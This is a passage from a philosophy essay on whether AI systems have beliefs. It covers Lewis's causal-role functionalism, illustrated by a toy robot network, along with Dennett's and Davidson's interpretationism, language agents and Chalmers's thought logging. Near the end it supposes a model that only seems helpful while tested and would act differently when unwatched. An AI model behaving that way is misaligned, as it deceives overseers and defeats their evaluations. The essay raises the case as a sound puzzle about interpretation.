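Lewis proposed that mental words mean what they would mean if people had invented beliefs as a theory, though he called that story a myth. He also came to think that stating the principles of folk psychology is harder than it sounds. By 1994 he compared our knowledge of them to our knowledge of grammar, because we can tell whether a particular explanation fits the principles but can't list them.

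The words that remain after step 3 must not themselves imply mental states. "You kicked the ball to your teammate" implies something about what you meant to do. Lewis points out that we could say instead that your body moved in a way that would have sent a suitably placed ball to a suitably placed player. Similarly, saying that a language model "answered that the tower is in Paris" implies a mental state, so we could say instead that it "produced the word 'Paris' after this text".

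### A robot with two mental states

A hypothetical robot sits at a junction between two bays. Its charger is sometimes in the left bay and sometimes in the right, and the robot sees it only occasionally. A toy psychology for this robot has two mental terms: *b*, the belief that the charger is in the left bay, and *d*, the desire to recharge. The psychology consists of three platitudes.

- A view of the charger in the left bay causes *b*, which lasts until the charger comes into view in the right bay.
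- A low battery causes *d*, which lasts until the battery is full.
- *b* and *d* together cause the robot to drive to the left bay, and neither does so alone.

In a shorter notation, the whole theory is

T[*b*, *d*] = (*Left* causes *b*, and *b* lasts until *Right*) ∧ (*Low* causes *d*, and *d* lasts until *Full*) ∧ (*b* with *d* causes *Drive*, and neither alone does).

Its Ramsey sentence is

∃*x*∃*y* T[*x*, *y*].

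In words, there are states *x* and *y* such that a view of the charger on the left causes *x*, a low battery causes *y*, each lasts as long as the theory requires, and the two together send the robot to the left bay. The mental terms have gone. The definition of *b*, in the form Lewis gave in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), is

*b* = ι*x* ∃*y* ∀*u*∀*v* (T[*u*, *v*] ↔ (*u* = *x* ∧ *v* = *y*)),

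where ι is short for "the". It says that *b* is the state *x* that, together with some state *y*, makes up the one and only pair of states that fits the theory. The definition of *d* is the same except that it picks out the second member of the pair. Each role mentions the other state, which might look circular, but no mental term appears on the right-hand side.

Now suppose that the robot runs on a network with two hidden units, each either on (1) or off (0), and that training has produced these rules:

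- Unit 1 is on at the next moment if *Left* + *h*₁ − *Right* > 0.5.
- Unit 2 is on at the next moment if *Low* + *h*₂ − *Full* > 0.5.
- The robot drives to the left bay if *h*₁ + *h*₂ > 1.5.

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the current values of the two units, and each of the other terms is 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Unit 1 switches on when the charger appears on the left, then keeps itself on until the charger appears on the right. Unit 2 does the same with the battery. The robot drives when both units are on and the sum is 2, but stays put when only one is on and the sum is 1.

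The only pair of unit states in the network that fits the theory is unit 1's being on and unit 2's being on, in that order. The camera's signal also begins when the charger comes into view and helps to cause the drive, but it does not fit because it stops when the charger is out of sight. If the theory had no condition on how long *b* lasts, the signal would have been a rival candidate. Lewis notes in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that a stronger theory runs less risk that several things will fit it, but more risk that nothing will.

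### The identification argument

We can infer what the belief is from its definition and an examination of the network. Lewis gives the argument in this form.

- Belief is the occupant of role *R*, by the definition of the word.
- State *N* is the occupant of role *R*, by scientific investigation.
- Therefore belief is state *N*.

For the robot, *N* is the state of unit 1 being on. Lewis argued that anyone who accepts both premises has already accepted the conclusion that the mental state is the neural state. He was arguing against the common view that scientists find that the two states always go together and then decide, for simplicity, to treat them as one.

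The second premise is harder to establish than it may seem. Suppose the robot has a small lamp that lights up whenever unit 1 is on. We could predict where the robot will go equally well from the lamp or the unit, but the lamp has no effect on the drive, so it does not occupy the role. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may find a pattern of activation that accompanies talk of the Eiffel Tower but has no effect on the model's output.

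The conclusion is also contingent, since training could have given unit 2 the causal role that unit 1 has. "The belief" would then have referred to a state of unit 2, although unit 1's state would still have been identical to itself. Philosophers who think that mental words get their reference from a causal history rather than a description would reject the first premise.

### When the fit is imperfect

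The definition requires exactly one set of states to fit folk psychology perfectly, which is unlikely in a brain or a trained network. Lewis therefore had to say what happens when this condition isn't met.

Suppose we remove the hidden units and connect the camera and the battery sensor directly to the motor. The robot now drives left only while the charger is in view and the battery is low. No state inside it persists as the theory requires, so *b* and *d*, like "phlogiston", refer to nothing.

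Lewis defines mental terms together, so they also fail to refer together. Suppose we keep unit 1 but make the robot go to the charger whether or not the battery is low. Unit 1 still tracks the charger, but no *pair* of states fits the theory, so strictly speaking neither *b* nor *d* refers to anything. This could matter for language models. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these models have robust internal representations of the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require. If we apply Lewis's definition strictly, a model with excellent representations and nothing like a desire has no beliefs.

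Lewis allowed a term to refer to something that fits its role imperfectly, as long as it fits closely enough and nothing else fits as well or better. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when Y really went at 11:37, the guests still know who Y is. Similarly, if unit 1 switches itself off after an hour, the toy theory is false, but *b* still refers to unit 1's being on. There is no sharp line between a close enough fit and one that is too loose. Lewis thought it indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from phlogiston chemistry, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

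Several states can also fit the theory equally well. This would happen if the robot had a unit 3 with the same inputs as unit 1 and the same way of keeping itself on, and the signals from units 1 and 3 to the motor were each multiplied by 0.7. Unit 2 with either of them would give 1.7, which is enough for a drive, but units 1 and 3 without unit 2 would give only 1.4, which is too little. Two pairs of states would then fit the theory. In 1970 and 1972 Lewis held that a term with more than one equally good fit names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. By 1994 Lewis leaned towards calling the term ambiguous. That seems better for networks, since it would be odd if adding a spare copy of a working state removed the robot's belief.

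If we lower the multiplier from 0.7 to 0.4, units 1 and 2 together give only 1.4, as do units 2 and 3, while all three give 1.8. Neither unit 1 nor unit 3 alone now fits the role, but their being on together does. We couldn't discover this just by checking which units go on when the charger is in the left bay, because units 1 and 3 both go on in either version. We would have to switch one of them off and see whether the robot still drives.

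### What a brain and two networks share

Suppose we train a second network for the same robot from different starting weights, and it learns a different solution, in which a unit that is normally on turns off when the charger appears in the left bay. A rat that keeps track of food in one of two bays might do so through the continued firing of a group of neurons. When different physical states play the same role in different systems, philosophers say that the mental state is multiply realized. Functionalists, who define mental states by their roles, disagree about what the word "belief" names in such a case.

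| | Occupant functionalism | Role functionalism |
|---|---|---|
| What "belief" names in the first network | Unit 1's being on | Having some state that plays the role |
| What it names in the second network | The other unit's being off | The same property |
| What it names in the rat | The firing of certain neurons | The same property |
| What all three share | Being in whatever state plays the role in their kind | Belief itself |

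Lewis identifies a mental state with whatever occupies its causal role. He thinks these identities hold only within a kind of system, so human pain might be one state and Martian pain another. He agrees that all believers share a property, which he calls "being in" the state, but denies that this property is the belief, because beliefs cause behaviour and he thinks the property is too much of a mixture to cause anything. Citing it as a cause would be like saying that some meat cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, when somebody fried it in Footscray. Whether role properties can be causes is part of a wider dispute about causation at different levels.

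Lewis thought his opponents had the right two properties in mind but had given them the wrong names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* presents his theory as reconciling the motives for functionalism with those for the identity theory. The two versions of functionalism do differ about what mental terms refer to. For the occupant functionalist, "the robot's belief" refers to a state of the robot's circuits, while for the role functionalist it refers to a more abstract property, which the robot can have only if some state of its circuits plays the role. Both versions require an occupant, which is the second of the four strengths of commitment.

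Sometimes a difference in occupants is only apparent. Lewis imagines two calculators of the same design, each with a switch that selects which of two registers will hold the number to be carried. If one machine uses register A and the other register B, it is misleading to say that different states play the role, because in both it is played by a state of the register that the switch selects. Similarly, renumbering a network's hidden units while keeping every connection changes only the labels. But a common description of the occupant must do more than repeat the role, as "whatever keeps track of the charger and guides the drive" does for our two robots.

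The restriction to kinds also raises the question of what kind a trained network belongs to. Copies of one released model have the same weights, so they are an obvious choice. Suppose we cut the connection between unit 1 and the motor in one copy of our robot. When the charger appears on the left, unit 1 goes on, but the robot stays where it is however low its battery gets. On Lewis's account this copy still has the belief, because it is in the state that plays the role in its kind. Lewis wanted this result for people, so that his account would allow for someone whose mental states have quite abnormal causes and effects.

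*Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper, argues that if what is typical in a population largely settles what each member believes, we could interpret any individual as having any consistent set of beliefs. The paper treats this as a very serious problem but does not recommend giving up Lewis's kind of functionalism. An engineer could avoid the problem by treating the damaged copy as its own kind, but would then have to say that it has no belief about the charger, or at best a state close to one.

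### Beliefs in a text file

Some artificial systems store what look like beliefs in plain English. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds a sentence to the agent's "memory stream" for each thing the agent observes. The language model scores the memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the stream. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked them what activities they would like.

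Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that the agent believes something if its memory stream contains a declarative sentence with that content, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence to the effect that it does. They think Lewis's account implies "more or less directly" that such agents can have beliefs and desires, because the designers meant the sentences to play the roles that folk psychology gives to beliefs and desires. They allow that functionalists who take the roles from an empirical theory of human cognition might disagree, since these agents' internal workings are so unlike ours.

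Much of the evidence suggests that the sentences play the role, though the designers' intentions do not settle the matter. Suppose an observation adds the sentence "The café is closed on Friday" to the stream. Together with the goal of holding a party, that sentence can lead the agent to choose another day, and deleting it may change the plan. It is also a separate item of the kind that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in their network. We can partly answer their question about Clouseau. If the program passed the model a sentence about the train and none about the hotel, the stored sentence about the hotel was idle. If it passed on both, we would have to look inside the model to see which one it used.

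Lewis allows that a state that is a belief in one kind of system can occur in another kind without being a belief there. So it is no objection that the sentence would do nothing in an ordinary text file. Unit 1 being on would also do nothing in a network without the right connections.

Belief revision is harder to account for. Someone who believes that the café is closed and then finds it open normally stops believing that it is closed. If a program only adds sentences to a file, the old sentence stays there with a new one that contradicts it. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, the agent now believes both, though it may act only on the new one. The language model treats the old sentence as out of date, so the stored sentence alone does not play the whole causal role of a belief.

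The agent also relies on things that nobody wrote down. It invites people to a party because guests come if they know about it, but the stream need not contain a sentence stating this. If the agent believes it, the state that plays the belief's causal role is somewhere in the model's weights. Text in a file therefore fits that role fairly well for beliefs about what has happened to the agent lately, but not at all for most of its general knowledge. Even for recent events, a better candidate is a state of a larger part of the system, in which the sentence is in the file and the model is disposed to treat it as current.

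### When only the whole network fits

A language model with no memory file has no such sentences. Its knowledge of the Eiffel Tower may be as thoroughly mixed with other knowledge as Network A's was, and perhaps nothing smaller than the whole network has the right causes and effects. If so, the identification argument seems to prove too much. It would identify the model's beliefs about the tower and the Colosseum with the same state of the whole network, which would make them a single belief. Any desires the model had would also be that state.

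This confuses a network's total state with a state of the whole network. A belief and a desire can each involve every weight in a network and still be different states, just as a bell's pitch and loudness are both states of the whole bell but have different causes and effects. A harder blow changes the loudness and hardly affects the pitch. In the robot, the total state changes whenever the battery becomes full, whereas *b* has to last until the charger appears on the right, so given the platitudes, the total state cannot be the belief.

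Lewis's definition does not require a separate state for each proposition. In a note, Lewis considers the objection that there are as many beliefs to define as there are propositions to believe. He replies that it is better to speak of one state of belief, which relates people to propositions as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The platitudes would then be general claims about any proposition. The comparison is imperfect, because an object has only one temperature at a time while a person believes many things at once. A road map is a closer comparison, because a single map represents many distances that are not marked on it.

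It is hard to see how one undivided state could make it true that Clouseau used one of his beliefs and not the other. If it is a platitude that people can use one belief without using another, an undivided state only nearly fits the theory. Lewis allows near fits to count, so whether this state counts depends on how central we take the platitude to be.

The other difficulty is that an occupant may be too easy to find. Any model that reliably says "Paris" has the property of being disposed to say "Paris". If that property counted as the belief, every system with the right behaviour would have an inner state that plays the role, and the second strength of commitment would add nothing to the first. Lewis can reply that the occupant has to be a real cause and not a long list of alternatives. A vast lookup table might have one entry for "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and another for a request to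 plan a day's sightseeing, with nothing in common except that both answers are right. It would have no single state that causes all its answers about the tower. In a trained network, one change might shift all of these answers to Rome, along with the metro directions. That would be good evidence of a state that plays the role, even if the change had to alter every weight.

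## The view that a predictable pattern of behaviour is enough

Interpretationists hold that a system believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if that belief belongs to the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best rational sense of what the system does. Unlike Lewis, they don't require any one inner state behind the system's answers about the tower. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known defenders of this view, though they disagreed about how interpretation should work.

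Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, states the view with the help of an ideal interpreter, an idealized human being who makes no mistakes and has all the relevant evidence. A system believes that *p* if and only if such an interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to it. Her evidence can't include the system's beliefs, or the claim would be trivial. The claim doesn't make belief relative to the observer either, since an actual observer who disagrees with her is wrong. (Dennett used the word "interpretationism" for a relativist view that he rejected, but philosophers now commonly apply it to his own.)

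### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett distinguished three "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do, and one of his examples was a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, we predict its next move using the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and rely on how the program works, such as how it scores positions, assuming that nothing is broken. Byrne notes that such machines are too complicated for either method to be much use in practice. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as an intelligent opponent. Dennett's essay "True Believers" breaks this strategy into steps.

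1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that the system will do it.

Suppose a bishop attacks a chess program's queen. The program ought to believe that its queen is under attack, because its opponent has just made the move. It ought to want to win, and therefore to keep its queen. If the queen has only one safe square and nothing else on the board is worth losing it for, we can predict that the program will move it there. We can work this out in a few seconds without seeing any of the program's code. The prediction may be wrong, because programs blunder, and we can't use this method to predict things like how much electricity the move will use.

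Byrne finds hints in Dennett's first paper on the subject, from 1971, that talk of a program's beliefs is convenient but strictly false. In "True Believers" Dennett made the bolder claim that a system really believes something if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief, and that there is nothing more to believing it than this.

In a 1977 review of Fodor's book on the language of thought, Dennett described a chess programmer who said that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful to anyone about to play the program, but the program stored no sentence or rule about bringing the queen out early. The tendency came from many parts of the program working together. Fodor could call this a derivative belief, but Dennett argued that we know the attribution is right before we know anything about how the program stores information.

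### Stripes, gliders and stockbrokers

A strategy for making predictions can work well even if it involves things that don't exist. For example, sailors can navigate by pretending that the stars are lights on a sphere that turns around the earth. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained why he thought beliefs are more real than that sphere.

He began with frames of black and white dots, each showing the same stripes with a different amount of random noise. Suppose a frame has 900 dots. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits. If only 9 dots depart from the stripes, it is much shorter to describe the stripes and then say which 9 are wrong. There are C(900, 9) ways to choose 9 dots out of 900, so identifying the right set takes

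log₂ C(900, 9) ≈ 70 bits.

With 90 wrong dots the figure rises to about 418 bits, and with 225 to about 725. With 450 it is about 895, and describing the stripes uses up the few bits saved. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list. The stripes are therefore real even in a frame with 225 mistakes, and would be real even if nobody had noticed them. Similarly, a person can have beliefs and desires that explain most of what they do, despite frequent lapses.

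Dennett's other example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. These are the only rules, but some shapes behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who spots one can predict, without applying the rules to any cell, that it will be 25 squares further along after 100 steps if nothing gets in its way. Dennett also imagined an enormous arrangement of cells that works as a chess-playing computer. We could predict its next move by calculating every cell, or by working out what a good player would do.

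The case for beliefs works in the same way. In "True Believers", Martians who know physics perfectly watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict every movement of his fingers and lips. But unless they see him as someone who wants to buy shares, they will miss that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements. A purely physical description doesn't show what those movements have in common.

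This is also a reply to Ramsey and colleagues, who could find nothing in connectionist terms that their networks shared. For Dennett, networks that store the information that dogs have fur can share a pattern of behaviour, whatever their weights. Ramsey and colleagues could answer that the belief was supposed to explain the behaviour, not just summarize it. An interpretationist can partly accept this. A glider's path explains why a certain cell comes on at a certain step, although the glider is only a pattern of cells. Similarly, a belief might explain one of a network's answers by relating it to the rest of what the network does.

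Dennett's view therefore involves only the weakest of the four commitments, that some physical process produces the behaviour. Byrne adds that interpretationists can still hold that beliefs depend on physical facts, because an ideal interpreter would attribute different beliefs to two systems only if the systems or their surroundings differed physically. This dependence does not imply that any particular physical state is the belief.

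### What the interpreter may know

Dennett's ideal interpreter uses our everyday methods better than we do. Byrne suggests that she can use anything ordinary people would treat as evidence, even blinking or reddening ears. Davidson's "radical interpreter" starts with much less evidence. She is like a scientist in an utterly strange land, who can observe, for example, that someone produced the sounds "es regnet" while it was raining.

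What people say depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean. If "es regnet" means that it is raining, the speaker has a true belief about the weather. If it means that it is snowing, the speaker has a false one. Davidson's way out was a principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that people are mostly right about their obvious surroundings and mostly consistent, and chooses meanings and beliefs together so that they come out that way. In his official version she also knows at the start which sentences the speaker holds true. Byrne objects that holding a sentence true is already a mental state. Davidson thought that meaning must be open to public view, so by his own standards the evidence should consist only of sounds, movements and circumstances. (Davidson also held that every mental event is a physical event, but his interpreter does not need to know which.)

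David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a different starting point. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, but nothing about his mind. He then asked how we could work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis's constraints resemble Davidson's. Karl's attitudes should give him good reasons for what his body does, and he should believe what someone with his history of evidence ought to believe.

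Chalmers adds a third kind of interpretation for artificial systems, in which the interpreter knows the system's algorithm, its computational states and any relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, this includes its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

| Kind of interpretation | What the interpreter starts with | Could she tell a chess program from a lookup table with the same moves? |
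|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (Davidson, Dennett) | What the system does, and in what circumstances | No |
| Physical (Lewis) | All the physical facts about the system | Yes |
| Computational (Chalmers) | Its algorithm and computational states, with relevant facts about its environment | Yes |

Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a "real-life task". Chalmers puts this down largely to our ignorance of Karl's brain, and points out that we know nearly all the computational facts about a network. But Lewis gives a different reason in the passage that Byrne quotes. He was asking how the physical facts make it the case that Karl believes what he does, not how anyone could find out what Karl believes. Byrne concludes that Lewis was not an interpretationist in Dennett's sense, because the interpreter is a figure of speech that Lewis could drop. Dennett and Davidson need an interpreter who has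 beliefs of her own. Byrne therefore doubts that their view can be an account of what belief consists in, since it takes those beliefs for granted.

An interpreter can look inside a network without having to find a separate state for each belief. Chalmers says that his project does not require a language of thought, and that a connectionist system could have propositional attitudes without being built around them. The weights and activations are evidence about what the network believes, but the best interpretation of that evidence might still attribute beliefs to the network as a whole.

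### Dispositions without an interpreter

Eric Schwitzgebel has developed a closely related view that doesn't require an interpreter. On his account, to believe something is to have roughly the dispositions to act, feel and think that we associate with people who believe it. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will tend to say so when asked, to feel surprised on hearing that it is in Rome, and to conclude that they should go to France to see it. A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others, and then there may be no simple answer to whether they have the belief.

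A language model that names Paris when asked, but sends tourists to Rome when planning their holidays, would be such an in-between case. If models feel nothing, even a consistent model would match only part of the human stereotype. According to Chalmers, Schwitzgebel has also offered an engineered notion, "belief*", to set aside questions about consciousness.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare interpretationism with "narrow" dispositionalism, which explains belief and desire by dispositions to behave. On both views, the conditions for having an attitude are publicly observable. Many dispositionalists agree with interpretationists that we can't define belief without desire. The belief that a café is closed keeps people away if they want coffee, but it might attract a burglar. In the simulated town of Smallville, the agent with the Valentine's party had a long series of conversations with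 its neighbours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal of holding a party, little would unify those conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape. This argument doesn't rely on the sentences in the agent's memory file, so it would work just as well if the agent stored its plans in a form nobody could read.

### Believers made of conversations

Interpretationism applies easily to language models, because it doesn't require a transformer to resemble a brain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use it to address how a name that a model invents and goes on using could refer to something new. If a model only passes on what people have written, as a photocopier does, its words get their meaning from the original authors. That makes the new name's reference hard to explain, because no earlier author used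 that name for that thing. One explanation is that the model intends to refer to the thing. An interpretationist can accept this if the hypothesis that the model has intentions explains its overall behaviour well, and need not identify any internal state as the intention.

In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended "objective interpretationism" about learned systems. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein explains the view by comparing psychology with geology. On his view, whether tectonic plates exist depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, which depends on whether they help explain what geologists observe. Likewise, if behaviour is the data of psychology, beliefs exist when the best theory of behaviour includes them. Nobody concludes that plates are merely "as if" objects, and Goldstein sees no more reason to say this about beliefs. The best theory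 also does not have to posit structured inner representations.

The newsletter's author replied that geologists infer plates as things with causes and effects of their own. This is a fair challenge to the comparison, because plates are slabs of rock, and geologists could be wrong about them even if the theory predicted every earthquake. If the best theory of behaviour needs beliefs only to organize its predictions, it is less clear that the theory gives us a reason to believe in anything beyond the pattern. If it needs them as causes, we can ask what in the system causes the behaviour. Goldstein can insist that being part of the best explanation is enough to make a belief real, which Dennett also thought.

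A more practical problem is that a single model can play a cheerful tutor for one user and a bitter pirate for another, and no consistent set of beliefs and desires seems to fit both. Goldstein's solution is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own attitudes. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to the memory threads of particular conversations, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. This changes what the Eiffel Tower sentence is about, because if the believer is a conversation, many believers share one set of weights, and the weights can't hold all their attitudes at once. The solution leaves open whether one conversation is coherent enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein think this depends on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting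 goals, and they find performance in games suggestive but not decisive.

### Does it matter what is inside?

If a pattern in behaviour is real whatever produces it, interpretationists might seem to have no use for research on the insides of networks. This question came up in a recent exchange about language. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that the structures linguists describe are real patterns in Dennett's sense, in both people and language models, even if no built-in circuit corresponds to them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) is their reply to commentators.

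Two of these commentators, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, thought that Futrell and Mahowald might have Dennett's account backwards. In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, whereas linguists offer a tidy theory of something that is messy underneath. Futrell and Mahowald replied that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life. Dennett noted that we believe things we have never thought about, such as that the moon isn't made of cheese. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, but the concept of belief is still useful for prediction.

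This reply is persuasive about patterns in general, since Dennett's criterion doesn't require the lower level to be simple. But the moon example shows less than they suggest, because Fodor's followers also deny that we have a separate state for beliefs we have never thought about. The hard cases are beliefs like Clouseau's, which he has thought about and may or may not have used.

Another commentator, Raphaël Millière, sympathizes with the idea of real patterns but thinks Futrell and Mahowald may undersell what researchers can learn by looking inside a model. He hopes researchers can test in detail which algorithms a model uses to solve a linguistic task. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm but expect less clear answers. They warn that if an interpretability method is too flexible, researchers can find structure in a network that isn't there. They also point out that if linguistic competence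 required a circuit that exactly implements some function, we wouldn't find that competence in networks or brains.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Two models could produce the same sentences by different algorithms, and Millière's methods might detect the difference. The pattern the models share would still be just as real. The difference would matter only to someone who had also made a claim about how the models produce that pattern. A linguist who says that a model *uses* a certain grammatical rule may well have made such a claim.

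### The table and the puppet

If behaviour is enough, then a machine with no thoughts might count as a believer. Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of a certain length, and the machine replies by finding one that begins the same way as the current conversation and reading out the next line. Byrne discusses a related case from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer uses a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given any past history and current stimulation. The body behaves exactly like a person, but Peacocke calls it a "Martian marionette" with no propositional attitudes.

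Egan's remote-controlled robot was similar, but its controllers were scientists who thought about what it should do. Byrne argues that thinking puppeteers would only confuse matters. If it mattered whether the puppeteers think, the interpreter would have to know whether the Martians themselves think or are puppets of the Venusians, and so on forever. The computer's distance from the body doesn't matter either, since we could shrink the computer and put it in the skull. That leaves a body controlled by a list, and Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict on it debatable.

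Dennett's usual reply to cases like Block's was that nobody could build the machine. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different strings of 100 words. Even if only a tiny fraction make sense, there are far too many to list in a universe with around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses well must therefore do something cleverer than look up its answers. This gives us good reason to think that the system in front of us isn't a table, but it doesn't settle whether a table would have beliefs. Interpretationists have to address that question because they offer their view as an account of what belief is for any possible system. Compression can't distinguish the table from a person, because their answers would contain the same pattern.

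The interpretationist can instead let the interpreter look inside the system. Byrne allows that if facts about the mechanism can show that something isn't a believer, the interpreter may have those facts. An interpreter who knew the physical or computational facts could then discover the list and refuse to attribute beliefs. This concedes less than it seems to, because the interpreter needs to check only that the behaviour doesn't come from a list. The interpretationist still requires less than Lewis did in his account of causal roles, since the interpreter need not find a state that plays the role of any particular belief. But the interpretationist must explain why a list rules out belief. If the reason is that nothing in the list connects the entry about the tower's location with the entry about a day's sightseeing, then she has begun to require an inner state that does connect them.

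### Thermostats, lecterns and ELIZA

Another objection is that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems, including some that nobody would seriously consider believers (DeVita, *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*). For example, we can correctly predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer.

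Dennett's own example was a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and so correctly predict that it won't move. But we could already predict this, and attributing beliefs to the lectern adds no further predictions. For the thermostat, "it turns on the heating below 18 degrees" is as short as any description in terms of beliefs and predicts as much. In the chess case, talking about beliefs and desires saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett thought that thermostats and people differ in degree, with no sharp line where belief begins.

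Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, disputes this view. He considers ELIZA, a 1966 program that matched users' input against stored patterns and often turned it into a question. We could say that ELIZA wants to know more about its user. But to Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel like one of degree.

Attributing curiosity to ELIZA stops predicting its behaviour fairly quickly, though. If a user types "I am a blorf", a curious person would ask what a blorf is. ELIZA would more likely ask how long the user had been one, which we can predict from its patterns but not from curiosity. A language model would probably ask what a blorf is, or admit that it doesn't know the word. So an interpretationist can explain why the two systems seem so different, but can't offer a difference in kind, which may be the point at issue for Congdon.

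Chalmers avoids part of the complaint by attributing only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. It is not much of a problem if ELIZA has a few of these. Congdon replies that we must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or a quasi-belief. Chalmers suspects that this question is at least partly verbal, because the word "belief" covers several notions. We can use a report of a quasi-belief to predict what the model will do, whichever of these notions the quasi-belief also satisfies.

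### Rival interpretations and the thought log

Interpretationists also face the problem that different sets of attitudes can fit the same behaviour. If the robot from the last section drives to the left bay with a low battery, we can say it wants to recharge and believes the charger is there. We can also say it wants to avoid the charger and believes the charger is in the right bay. Charity rules out the second interpretation if the robot has just seen the charger on the left, but it is less clear that charity will always leave only one.

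This matters for a proposal Chalmers calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would use the computational facts about an AI system, and relevant facts about its environment, to produce a running list of its attitudes. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 (degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is probably impossible. Anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a log would have to include only active judgements, the most significant attitudes, or attitudes that match a search. Chalmers would also like logs of the system's reasons and of the mechanisms behind each attitude.

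*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises indeterminacy as an objection to this plan. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts for the log to record, and the log's contents would depend on choices the interpreter had already made.

The credence of 0.8 in the sample log illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the program chooses the move with the higher expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the program's credence in it and adding the results. A win is worth 1, a draw 0.6 and a loss 0. The program can either play the queen to f8, which will win or lose, or force a draw.

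- Queen to f8: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Forced draw: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.6

We can instead suppose that its credence is 0.5, and multiply all the values by 1.6 if the queen's move would win and by 0.4 if it would lose.

- Queen to f8: 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8
- Forced draw: 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.6

The totals are the same, so the program makes the same choice. We can adjust the values to do this for any other credence between 0 and 1, so we can't infer from the choice which credence is right. The second interpretation is strange, because it makes a draw worth four times as much if the move the program didn't play would have won. We would normally reject it for that reason, but that relies on an assumption about what a sensible chess player values, which the program's choices don't by themselves support.

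Looking inside the program could help, for example if it computes a number that tracks how often such moves win. Chalmers thinks that theories based only on how a system uses its states often leave the contents of those states indeterminate, and that we should also consider what information the states carry. The abstract's argument is meant to hold even with such evidence, since it allows interpreters to consider internal organization as well as behaviour. However, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal representations or circuits to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour. If they are right, a thought log would have to rest largely on behavioural evidence, which leaves credences open.

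Dennett and Davidson both accepted some indeterminacy. Byrne suggests that when two interpretations tie, the ideal interpreter should conclude that it is indeterminate whether the system has a belief they disagree about. A log could then record only what all the best interpretations share. For the chess program, the log would omit the credence but keep the preference for f8 over a draw, which is enough to predict the move.

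That would not be enough if the interpretations differed over something more important, such as whether a model wants to help its users or only wants to seem helpful while someone is testing it. Both may fit everything the model has done so far. But if the model would behave differently when it was sure that nobody was watching, the two interpretations don't fit its dispositions equally well, and an interpretationist can say that one of them is wrong, though it is difficult to find out which.

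## The view that content is a tool of the describer

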